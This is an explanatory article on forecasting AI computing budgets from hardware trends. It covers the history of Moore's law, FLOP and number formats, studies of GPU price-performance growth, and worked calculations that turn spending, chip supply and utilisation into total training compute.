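# Forecasting available computation from hardware trends, and how far conclusions depend on the forecast

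## What is available computation, and what does Moore's law say about it?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI systems will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person a month. The estimated date is seven years later if computation grows at the slower rate implied by OpenAI's spending projections than if it continues to grow at its past rate.

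Available computation is the amount of calculation that a person, company or state can carry out by a given date, with the machines and money they will have by then. Forecasts of it usually extend a trend in computer hardware. The forecaster then compares the computing budget, the number of operations a project can perform by that date, with the requirement, the number of operations the forecaster thinks the task needs. The forecast date is when the budget first exceeds the requirement. The growth rate behind the forecast may have been measured on past machines, projected from a model of what comes next, or just assumed. Its source matters a good deal, because a rate measured over ten years can easily become an assumption about the next fifty.

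### Speed and total work

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number holds its leading digits and its exponent separately, as scientific notation does, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers. A machine's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series of essays on hardware and AI forecasting, compares the total number of operations to a distance. Finding the quickest route between two towns might take ten million operations, and the time this takes depends on the machine's speed, as the time to travel a distance depends on the vehicle. People use "compute" for both the total and the speed, and the abbreviations are easily confused. Chip makers write TFLOPS for trillions of operations per second, while many AI papers write FLOPs for a total.

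Take one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that analysts also use as a yardstick, adding up chips of different kinds as so many "H100-equivalents". Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a chip at full speed for that long performs

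9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Real jobs run below a machine's peak speed, and the share of it they achieve is called utilisation. Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% for training AI models and 5% to 20% for common supercomputer work. At the training range, the single H100 would perform between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in the hundred days. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Ajeya Cotra assumed about one third in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, which would give 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

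Most of the loss comes from waiting for data. A computer has logic that does arithmetic, memory that holds numbers, and connections that carry numbers between the two. If the connections are too slow, the logic sits idle, and faster logic adds nothing. Peak FLOP/s can therefore be a poor guide to useful capacity, with errors in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) lists a comparison in which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity in FLOP/s grew only 2.6-fold, because the first measure also includes memory and communication between chips.

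### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, based the forecast that now bears his name on the cost of components. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from the fact that a piece of silicon in its package costs roughly the same however many components it carries, so each component gets cheaper as engineers add more. Past some point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one therefore depends on the technology of the time. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling about once a year, and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

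Moore had little evidence for his forecast. Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, all from 1959 to 1964. Moore forecast the number of components per chip at minimum cost, not how fast computer speed would grow.

Ten years later the annual doubling had roughly held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) counted a rise of about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959 (sixteen doublings in sixteen years). He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which designers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon, but thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He now forecast a doubling every two years by the end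 of the decade.

Larger chips and finer lines together give 20 × 32 = 640, a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore's forecast of one every two years was slightly more cautious than these factors imply. Its accuracy was also partly luck. Mollick (2006), a history of the law's changing forms, recounts that Moore expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining gains from cleverness over about five years. The chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so growth slowed almost at once to about the rate he had forecast.

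Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a number of laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. He quotes a business journal's version, that chip performance doubles every eighteen months, which changes both the quantity and the rate. Intel's *Press Kit* is closer to the 1975 version, stating that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

### Four quantities under one name

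People use "Moore's law" for at least four things. Transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, is the closest to what Moore counted. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers density to the count per chip because a manufacturer can also raise that count by making the chip bigger or by putting several pieces of silicon in one package. Chip speed is operations per second. Energy efficiency is operations per unit of energy, and its trend is called Koomey's law. Price-performance is the speed that one dollar of hardware buys, preferably adjusted for inflation, and a computing budget depends on it most directly.

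In Zhang's account, the distinction between transistor count and speed hardly mattered until about 2005, because the two grew at about the same rate. Each new generation of chips had a clock about 40% faster, and doubling the transistors allowed a better design that added about another 41% (a factor of the square root of two, by a rule of thumb). Together, these gains made each generation about 1.97 times as fast as the last.

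Then clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began to put several processor cores on a chip. More cores help only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the whole job more than ten times faster. Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single sequential calculation did not keep pace with them.

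For other work, performance has grown faster than transistor counts would suggest. The main example in *Transformative AI and Compute* is the move from general-purpose processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which have many simple arithmetic units working in parallel. GPUs suit neural network training because it consists largely of matrix multiplications, whose parts can be computed at the same time. The right trend therefore depends on the job. A forecaster who applies the GPU trend to a long sequential calculation will overestimate performance, and one who applies the trend for general-purpose processors to AI training will underestimate it.

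Chip prices can also change independently of performance. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the company's P100, in constant dollars, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, so the growth in chip speed overstates the buyer's gain by a factor of more than five. Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in the same data, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what customers pay Nvidia. Some of the TPU's advantage therefore comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from smaller transistors.

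### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity that grows by a factor *g* every year is *g*ᵗ times as large after *t* years. Its doubling time in years is log 2 / log *g*, and its growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) is log₁₀ *g* a year. Dividing 0.301 (log₁₀ 2) by the OOM figure gives the doubling time.

The three measured rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The other three are Moore's two forecasts and the popular eighteen-month version of his law. The ten-year column shows only what each rate would produce if it held.

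| Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Gain in ten years | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 2 years | 0.15 | 32× | Components per chip, forecast of 1975 |
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54× | AI chip performance per dollar, measured since 2023 |
| 1.59× | 18 months | 0.20 | 100× | Chip performance, popular "Moore's law" |
| 2× | 1 year | 0.30 | 1,000× | Components per chip, forecast of 1965 |
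| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 9,500× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, measured since 2024 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million× | Computation used to train leading language models, measured since 2020 |

Rates that look close in the first column are far apart in the fourth. The units are also easy to confuse. Growth of 40% a year is a factor of 1.4, whereas growth of 0.40 OOM a year is a factor of 2.5.

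OOMs are convenient because you can combine growth factors by adding their OOMs instead of multiplying. If a dollar buys 0.17 OOM more computing speed each year and a company doubles its spending each year (0.30 OOM), the speed it can buy grows by 0.47 OOM a year, or about threefold.

A trend's doubling time can be used to estimate when it will reach a given level. Over long spans, an error in the doubling time shifts that date far more than an error in the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, in which the evaluation group METR set out its measure of AI progress, gives an example. OpenAI's model o1 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person 39 minutes. Reaching tasks that take a month of working time would require about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the past rate of one doubling every 218 days. If o1 had started at 78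 minutes, the date would be one doubling earlier, or about seven months. If the doubling time had been twice as long, the wait would be 9.6 years.

### What one operation is worth

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. A standard 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) keeps about seven decimal digits, a 16-bit one (FP16) about three, and an 8-bit one (FP8) little more than one. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits to multiply them and are quicker to fetch from memory, so a chip can perform more operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Neural networks still work surprisingly well with coarse rounding, but many scientific calculations need more precision, and supercomputer users commonly work in 64 bits.

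The H100's published speeds show how easily such comparisons can mislead. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 67 trillion operations per second in FP32, 1,979 trillion in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. The FP16 and FP8 figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix. Without it, they are half as large, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page. FP8 is then still about thirty times faster than FP32, compared with four times under the rule of thumb. Much of the difference arises because the FP32 figure excludes tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix multiplication. Comparing an old chip's FP32 speed with a new chip's FP8 speed with sparsity could therefore show a 59-fold improvement even if both chips were H100s, while real progress of that size would take about ten years at 49% a year.

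One remedy is to hold the number format fixed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits throughout, which makes the series consistent but leaves out the gains AI companies got from shorter numbers. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format. By that measure the H100 scores about the same in FP16 (990 × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 × 8), so a change of format alone no longer counts as growth. The operation count for even a single training run may mix formats, since the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from layer to layer, according to NVIDIA's description of the chip's design.

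The gain from using shorter numbers runs out. Common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together give about an eightfold gain by the rule of thumb. A trend line fitted across those years includes that gain in its slope, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that the formats will keep shrinking.

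Better algorithms also let the same number of operations achieve more. Effective compute is training compute (the total FLOP used to train one AI model) multiplied by the gain from this algorithmic progress since a reference year. If a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 now takes 10²⁵, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

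## How fast has the computation that a dollar buys been growing?

Recent estimates of the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar range from about 30% to about 50% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Over the longer record, growth was much faster in some decades and much slower in others.

### Two centuries of falling prices

The longest careful series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gathers data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measures computing power in multiples of what a person can do with pencil and paper, taking seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and eighty to multiply them.

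No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. Nordhaus used addition times for the early machines, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and finally standard test programs, linking each measure to the next. He measured cost as the yearly expense of owning a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year, plus running costs. To check the linked index, he timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the index.

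The cost of a given amount of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, after inflation. Almost all of this decline came after 1944, when Nordhaus found a statistical break in the trend. Before then, the fitted decline is only 0.6% a year, too small to distinguish from zero, though he warned of large errors in the early data. Computing power per dollar doubled every 1.5 years in 1945–1955, and the doubling time rose to 1.6, 1.9 and then 3.2 years over the next three decades. It fell to 0.9 years in 1985–1995 and was 1.1 years in 1995–2006. Nordhaus left open what caused the slowdown.

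Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022 for general-purpose processors (CPUs). They matched chip prices to scores on standard test programs and allowed the growth rate to change in 2005 and 2015. Averaged over four tests, the doubling time for computation per dollar rose from 1.5 years in 2000–2005 to 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and 21 years in 2015–2022. Results for the last period varied widely between tests. The number of whole-number tasks per dollar still doubled about every six years, but the price of speed on a single floating-point task rose. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of chips good at such work.

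Nordhaus gives a growth rate of 45.1% a year for 1945–1955, and Coyle and Hampton give 19.5% for 2000–2005, but both mean a doubling every 1.5 years. The percentages differ because Nordhaus used natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton used logarithms to base 10, so their 19.5% means 0.195 orders of magnitude a year. In ordinary percentages, both rates are about 57% a year.

### Exponential or faster?

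Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed in an essay for the website Edge that the doubling time of price-performance had shrunk from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two years around 1950 and to about one year when he wrote. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* makes a similar claim about information technology more broadly, but questions whether the past trends are sustainable.

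The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from Kurzweil's book of 2005, contains a model of this "doubly exponential" growth. It assumes that computing power per unit of cost, *V*, is proportional to the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, so that *V* = *aW*. Suppose that better computers also help people learn, so that knowledge grows in proportion to *V*. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *bV* = *abW*,

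and both quantities grow exponentially at the constant rate *ab*. A rising rate needs another feedback, which Kurzweil describes in his Edge essay: as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. If those resources grow as e^(*ct*) and multiply the speed of learning, the growth rate becomes *ab* × e^(*ct*), which keeps increasing. This only works if research stays as productive as ever. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, the extra resources may do no more than hold the growth rate steady.

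Nordhaus's data fit the claim of steady acceleration poorly. They show almost no improvement in the early twentieth century, when Kurzweil's figures show a doubling every three years, and after 1945 the doubling time got longer in each decade until 1985. A flat stretch followed by a steep one also looks like an upward curve on a logarithmic chart, so the shape of a century-long chart is weak evidence for the claim. The best evidence for acceleration in the series is that growth was faster after 1980 than in 1945–1980, but Coyle and Hampton's results show that the faster growth did not last.

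*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online essay, defends the claim of super-exponential growth against this kind of evidence. It argues that any one technology, such as the GPU, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly, so a study of the last fifteen years captures one technology and misses the next, which may restore the faster trend. The essay adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart, estimates the current doubling time at 0.93 years and forecasts roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

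The essay's author admitted in the comments to fitting the curve by eye. One commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that successive hundredfold gains in performance per dollar, starting in 1997, had taken six, nine and eleven years, which is slower than exponential growth. Growth since then has also been slower than the essay predicted. A thousandfold gain in seven years requires growth of 2.7 times a year, but Epoch AI measured 1.49 times a year for 2023–2025. At that rate, the gain over seven years would be 16-fold, or 35-fold at the top of Epoch's 90% interval. A new kind of hardware could still arrive before 2030, but a forecaster who counts on it has to assume a growth rate without measurements to support it.

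### Graphics processors since 2006

Epoch AI's 2022 study merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its price. A line fitted to all of them showed speed per dollar doubling every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for 26 chips that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the best-value chips of each month.

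For forecasts about AI, Epoch AI recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years rather than the 2.07 years found for chips used in AI research. AI researchers had used mid-range chips in the early years and the best ones later, so the price-performance of their chips would have risen quickly even if no line of chips had improved faster than the rest.

A single trend line can also hide a change in the growth rate. When Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend in Epoch AI's data to change slope in 2015, they found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years before that point and every 3.7 years after it. In 2022, the most recent evidence therefore suggested slower growth than the headline figure.

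Newer studies of AI hardware have found faster growth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 chips that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Price-performance grew by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit. Speed grew faster, by 62% a year in 16-bit (doubling every 1.43 years) and 51% in 32-bit (every 1.67 years), but release prices also rose by about 15% a year.

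In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that follows what buyers actually bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold, covering 24 models, and divided by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units).

The computation that a dollar buys has grown at a fitted rate of 49% a year in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

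The table converts the main price-performance results to ordinary yearly growth.

| Study | Hardware and period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds, 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds, 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
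| Epoch AI | GPUs in 32-bit, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 32-bit, 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

### How a change of product mix makes a trend

Hardly any of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 data became much better value while they were on sale. Average performance per dollar rose mainly because buyers moved from one chip to another. The following example covers only the H100 line (which includes the similar H200) and the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, over the two quarters in which the change began. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars.

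| Quarter | H100: performance per dollar | H100: spending | GB200: performance per dollar | GB200: spending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q3 | 0.90 | 23.0 | none sold | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2024 Q4 | 0.90 | 19.6 | 1.72 | 7.7 | 1.13 |
| 2025 Q1 | 0.98 | 8.7 | 1.73 | 19.8 | 1.50 |

The average computation per dollar rose by 67% in half a year. The H100 improved by 9%, because its price fell, and the GB200 by less than 1%. The rest of the rise came from spending shifting to the GB200, which was better value. The gain to buyers was real, but a gain of this kind can't repeat until another generation of chips arrives.

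The 49% a year comes from a straight line fitted through one such step. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the twelve quarters, so the interval reflects how much the fit depends on particular quarters, but not how uncertain the size and timing of the next step are. A ten-year forecast would span several generations of chips, so the longer Nvidia series is probably a better guide for it than these three years, even though the price data in that series are worse.

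The estimate also depends on the mix of processor types. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index without knowing how much people used each. With the same chips and prices, the combined doubling time after 2015 was 16 years if the GPU share grew by 10% a year to reach 5% by 2022, but 3.6 years if it grew by 30% a year to reach 50%.

### Why the rates differ

Inflation adjustment explains part of the gap between the two 2026 studies. Epoch AI adjusted prices for inflation, and Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%, which is four percentage points above the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic.

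Number formats explain more of the disagreement. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 then raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over the study's eighteen years, a tenfold jump amounts to 0.056 OOM a year, more than a third of the 16-bit price-performance trend of 0.149 OOM a year.

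Mixing number formats can inflate a trend much more. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that AI chips became a thousand times faster between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with sparse 4-bit arithmetic on the new one. By the usual rule of thumb, shorter numbers account for a factor of four and sparsity for another factor of two, which leaves a factor of about 130.

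Estimates for the same number format can still differ because researchers choose different chips and circuits. An Epoch AI study that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite found that 16-bit computation per dollar grew 30% a year, 11 percentage points less than they found. The Epoch AI study covered 170 devices from several makers and put tensor cores in a separate trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single trend, because tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same space on a chip. That seems right for AI training, which can use whichever is faster, but it would be wrong for a program that can't run on tensor cores.

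Estimates also depend on whether a study follows the fastest chips or all of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the fastest Nvidia chip of each year sped up faster than the whole range (69% a year against 62% in 16-bit arithmetic), but its price also rose faster (23% against 15%). Growth per dollar was therefore two to three points lower for the fastest chips.

Measured growth also depends on which prices are used. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data-centre chips, and large buyers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis. Prices also change after launch. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, which means the same chip's performance per dollar rose by 25% after adjusting for inflation. Because Epoch counts Google's chips at procurement cost, a shift in spending from Nvidia to Google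 would also raise the measured average, even if outside customers got no more computation per dollar.

Many users rent computing power instead of buying hardware. Coyle and Hampton tracked the performance-adjusted price of two popular kinds of Amazon cloud server in the UK. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Rental prices are closer to what a small project pays than hardware prices are, but they depend on competition as well as hardware.

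All the GPU studies use peak speed from the makers' specifications. Nvidia calculates its peak figures at a clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Using peak speed affects the measured growth rate only if the share of the peak that real jobs achieve changes over time. Suppose that share fell from 50% to 40% over two years while peak performance per dollar grew by 49% a year. Useful performance per dollar would then grow by only 33% a year.

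Test programs measure achieved speed, but different tests can give different growth rates. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests on the same 30 computers over the same eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 27% a year and the other by 46%, and the testers could not explain the difference.

### Are operations still the right unit?

Chip designs have begun to diverge, which makes peak FLOP/s, already an imperfect guide to useful work, even less reliable. Groq and Cerebras build chips that hold data in on-chip memory, which reduces delays in fetching it, and Etched wires the operations of one type of neural network directly into the silicon. If a different design replaces GPUs, the growth rate of past GPUs may also be a poor guide to the future, since each design has its own bottleneck.

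Even among ordinary GPUs, memory and arithmetic have improved at very different rates. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar, or how fast a dollar's worth of chip can fetch data, grew by only about 8% a year, doubling every nine years. For a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory, that may be a better guide than the 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips, which some scientific work depends on, peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, as the company gave the chip space to AI.

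There are still good reasons to use peak specifications. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend them because they are available for every chip since 2007 and comparable across chips, whereas no set of real AI tasks covers the whole period. Unusual designs also remain a small part of the market. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 line and Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips accounted for about 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. That share is somewhat overstated because the data leave out Groq, Cerebras and several other makers. This omission also means that a move towards their chips would not appear in the series until someone had estimated their sales and prices.

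Forecasters also tend to state the requirement in operations, so they need the budget in the same unit. It makes sense to keep FLOP for that comparison and to use a utilisation figure measured on the same kind of job. If memory limits the job, they should also check the trend in bandwidth.

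## How is a growth rate turned into a total budget of computation?

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. To get a budget in FLOP, a forecaster also needs to know how much money the project spends, what share of peak speed it achieves and how long it runs. The budget is the product of all four quantities, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. A forecaster can work out the same total from the chips that factories produce, which helps show what a forecast in dollars leaves out.

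### From dollars to operations

For a project that buys its own chips,

computing budget = spending on chips × peak speed per dollar × utilisation × running time.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number). Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips at that price and uses them to train a model in 16-bit arithmetic for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

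1. The chips' peak speed is 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²¹ bit-operations per second.
2. Dividing by 16 bits gives 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 88,000 H100s.
3. At 40% utilisation, the company gets 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
4. Over a hundred days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), the total is about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An error in any input changes the total in the same proportion. Utilisation of 20% would give 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 70% would give 5.3 × 10²⁶. The choice of chip affects the total even more. A billion dollars of H100s at their 2025 price of $26,000 each would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same run, while a billion dollars of Google's TPU v6e, at the price Google itself pays, would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶.

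The billion dollars pays for chips alone. The company must also pay for servers, networking, land, a building, cooling and a substation, and then for electricity, water, maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Hardware is therefore about 68% of the capital cost, and chips are only part of the hardware. A company with $1 billion for the whole project could spend at most $680 million on chips, which would cut the total to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP or less.

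On the other hand, the company still owns the chips when the run ends. In a model of a one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI spread the capital costs over the equipment's life, added running costs and got about $8.5 billion a year. The figure is $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, or $7 billion if it lasts seven. A hundred days would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.6 billion, compared with $44 billion to build the data centre. People use "the cost of a training run" for both amounts, and confusing them can make a forecast wrong by a factor of ten or twenty.

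Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why the cost of using a cluster should be kept separate from the cost of buying it. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million. To perform that many operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, xAI would have needed about 146,000 H100 chips, which would cost $3.8 billion to buy. The $500 million is therefore plausible as the cost of using such a cluster for a few months, but too low to be its purchase price.

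If spending means the cost of using the hardware, running time drops out of the formula, because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Training compute then equals cost multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI reports that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured factor of 5 for training compute. The match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure starts in 2020. But the 41% annual growth in price-performance that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over eighteen years would give 4.9, so the result does not depend much on which estimate you use.

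Most of this growth comes from higher spending. If the company in the example spent another $1 billion five years later, with price-performance still rising by 49% a year, it would get 7.3 times as much computation, or 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For its computation budget to grow fivefold every year instead, with the same running time and utilisation, it would have to spend about $430 billion on chips that year.

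If Nvidia cut its profit margin and halved its prices, every buyer could get twice as much computation for the same money without any change in the chips. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight. A forecaster who applied the trend in hardware prices to a project that rents its chips would have got the direction of the price change wrong for those months.

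### From silicon to operations

Starting from production instead of money,

computing budget = chip area produced × peak speed per unit of area × share used in the run × utilisation × running time.

Factories make chips on round silicon wafers and then cut the chips apart. According to Epoch AI, about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of the most advanced kinds went into the chips of 2025, and the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of them. That is roughly 400,000 wafers. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so their total area is 2.8 × 10¹⁰ square millimetres.

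AI chip sales in 2025 were roughly 13 million H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the area gives 4.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per square millimetre of wafer. The billion-dollar purchase is 0.7% of the year's sales. Multiplying the area, the speed per area and that share, for 100 days at 40% utilisation, gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP again. The agreement isn't an independent check, because the speed per area comes from the sales estimate. The calculation is useful because it shows what would have to increase for the budget to grow: the number of wafers, the fraction of them that becomes AI chips, the speed per area, or the share that one project gets.

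Wafer production grew much more slowly than AI computing power. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's data on chip components add up to 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 53%, while the computing power of newly installed AI chips grew 2.7-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 had to come from a larger share of wafers going to AI chips and more speed per unit of chip area.

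This version doesn't use prices or margins, but it omits the high-bandwidth memory an AI chip needs (stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor) and the advanced packaging that joins the two. AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025. Memory and packaging therefore left almost no room for output to grow, but an estimate based only on wafers would have implied that it could grow eightfold at once, because AI chips used only 12% of the wafer supply.

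Both formulas describe the same chips, so if a forecast from spending and a forecast from production disagree, at least one input is wrong. A common candidate is the assumption that margins stay fixed. If buyers stopped increasing their spending and chip makers had to compete for orders, prices could fall, and the spending forecast would be too low for a while.

### Sales, working chips and one project's share

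The computing power of the chips sold in a year is a flow. The chips already in use are a stock, and a training run uses part of that stock. Suppose yearly sales have been growing by a factor *g* for a long time and now stand at *F*. All the chips ever sold then add up to

*F* × (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …) = *F* / (1 − 1/*g*),

so the last year's sales make up a share of 1 − 1/*g*. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the last year accounts for 60% of all the computing power ever sold and the last two years for 84%. The real share for 2025 was about two thirds, because the stock tripled that year.

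Old chips contribute little to the total when growth is fast. At growth of 2.5 times a year, chips more than five years old make up 1% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, which makes little difference for now. At growth of 1.2 times a year, chips that old would make up 40%, and a count that ignored retirements could be much too high.

Sales and stock grow at the same rate only while that rate is steady. If sales stopped growing after growing 2.5 times a year for a long period, the stock would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. A slowdown in sales therefore takes several years to show up fully in the available computing power. Growth in quarterly sales has fallen from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times since 2024. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant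 and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

New chips also take time to put into use. Buyers had received roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch AI chose these delays partly because CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months.

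To get from the stock to a total number of operations, you add up its speed over time. Sixteen million H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speed starts at *R* operations a year and grows by a factor *g* each year, the total after *t* years is

*R* × (*g*ᵗ − 1) / ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.5 times a year, a project that used the whole growing stock for five years would perform as many operations as today's machines could in 105 years. About 60% of the work would come in the last of the five years.

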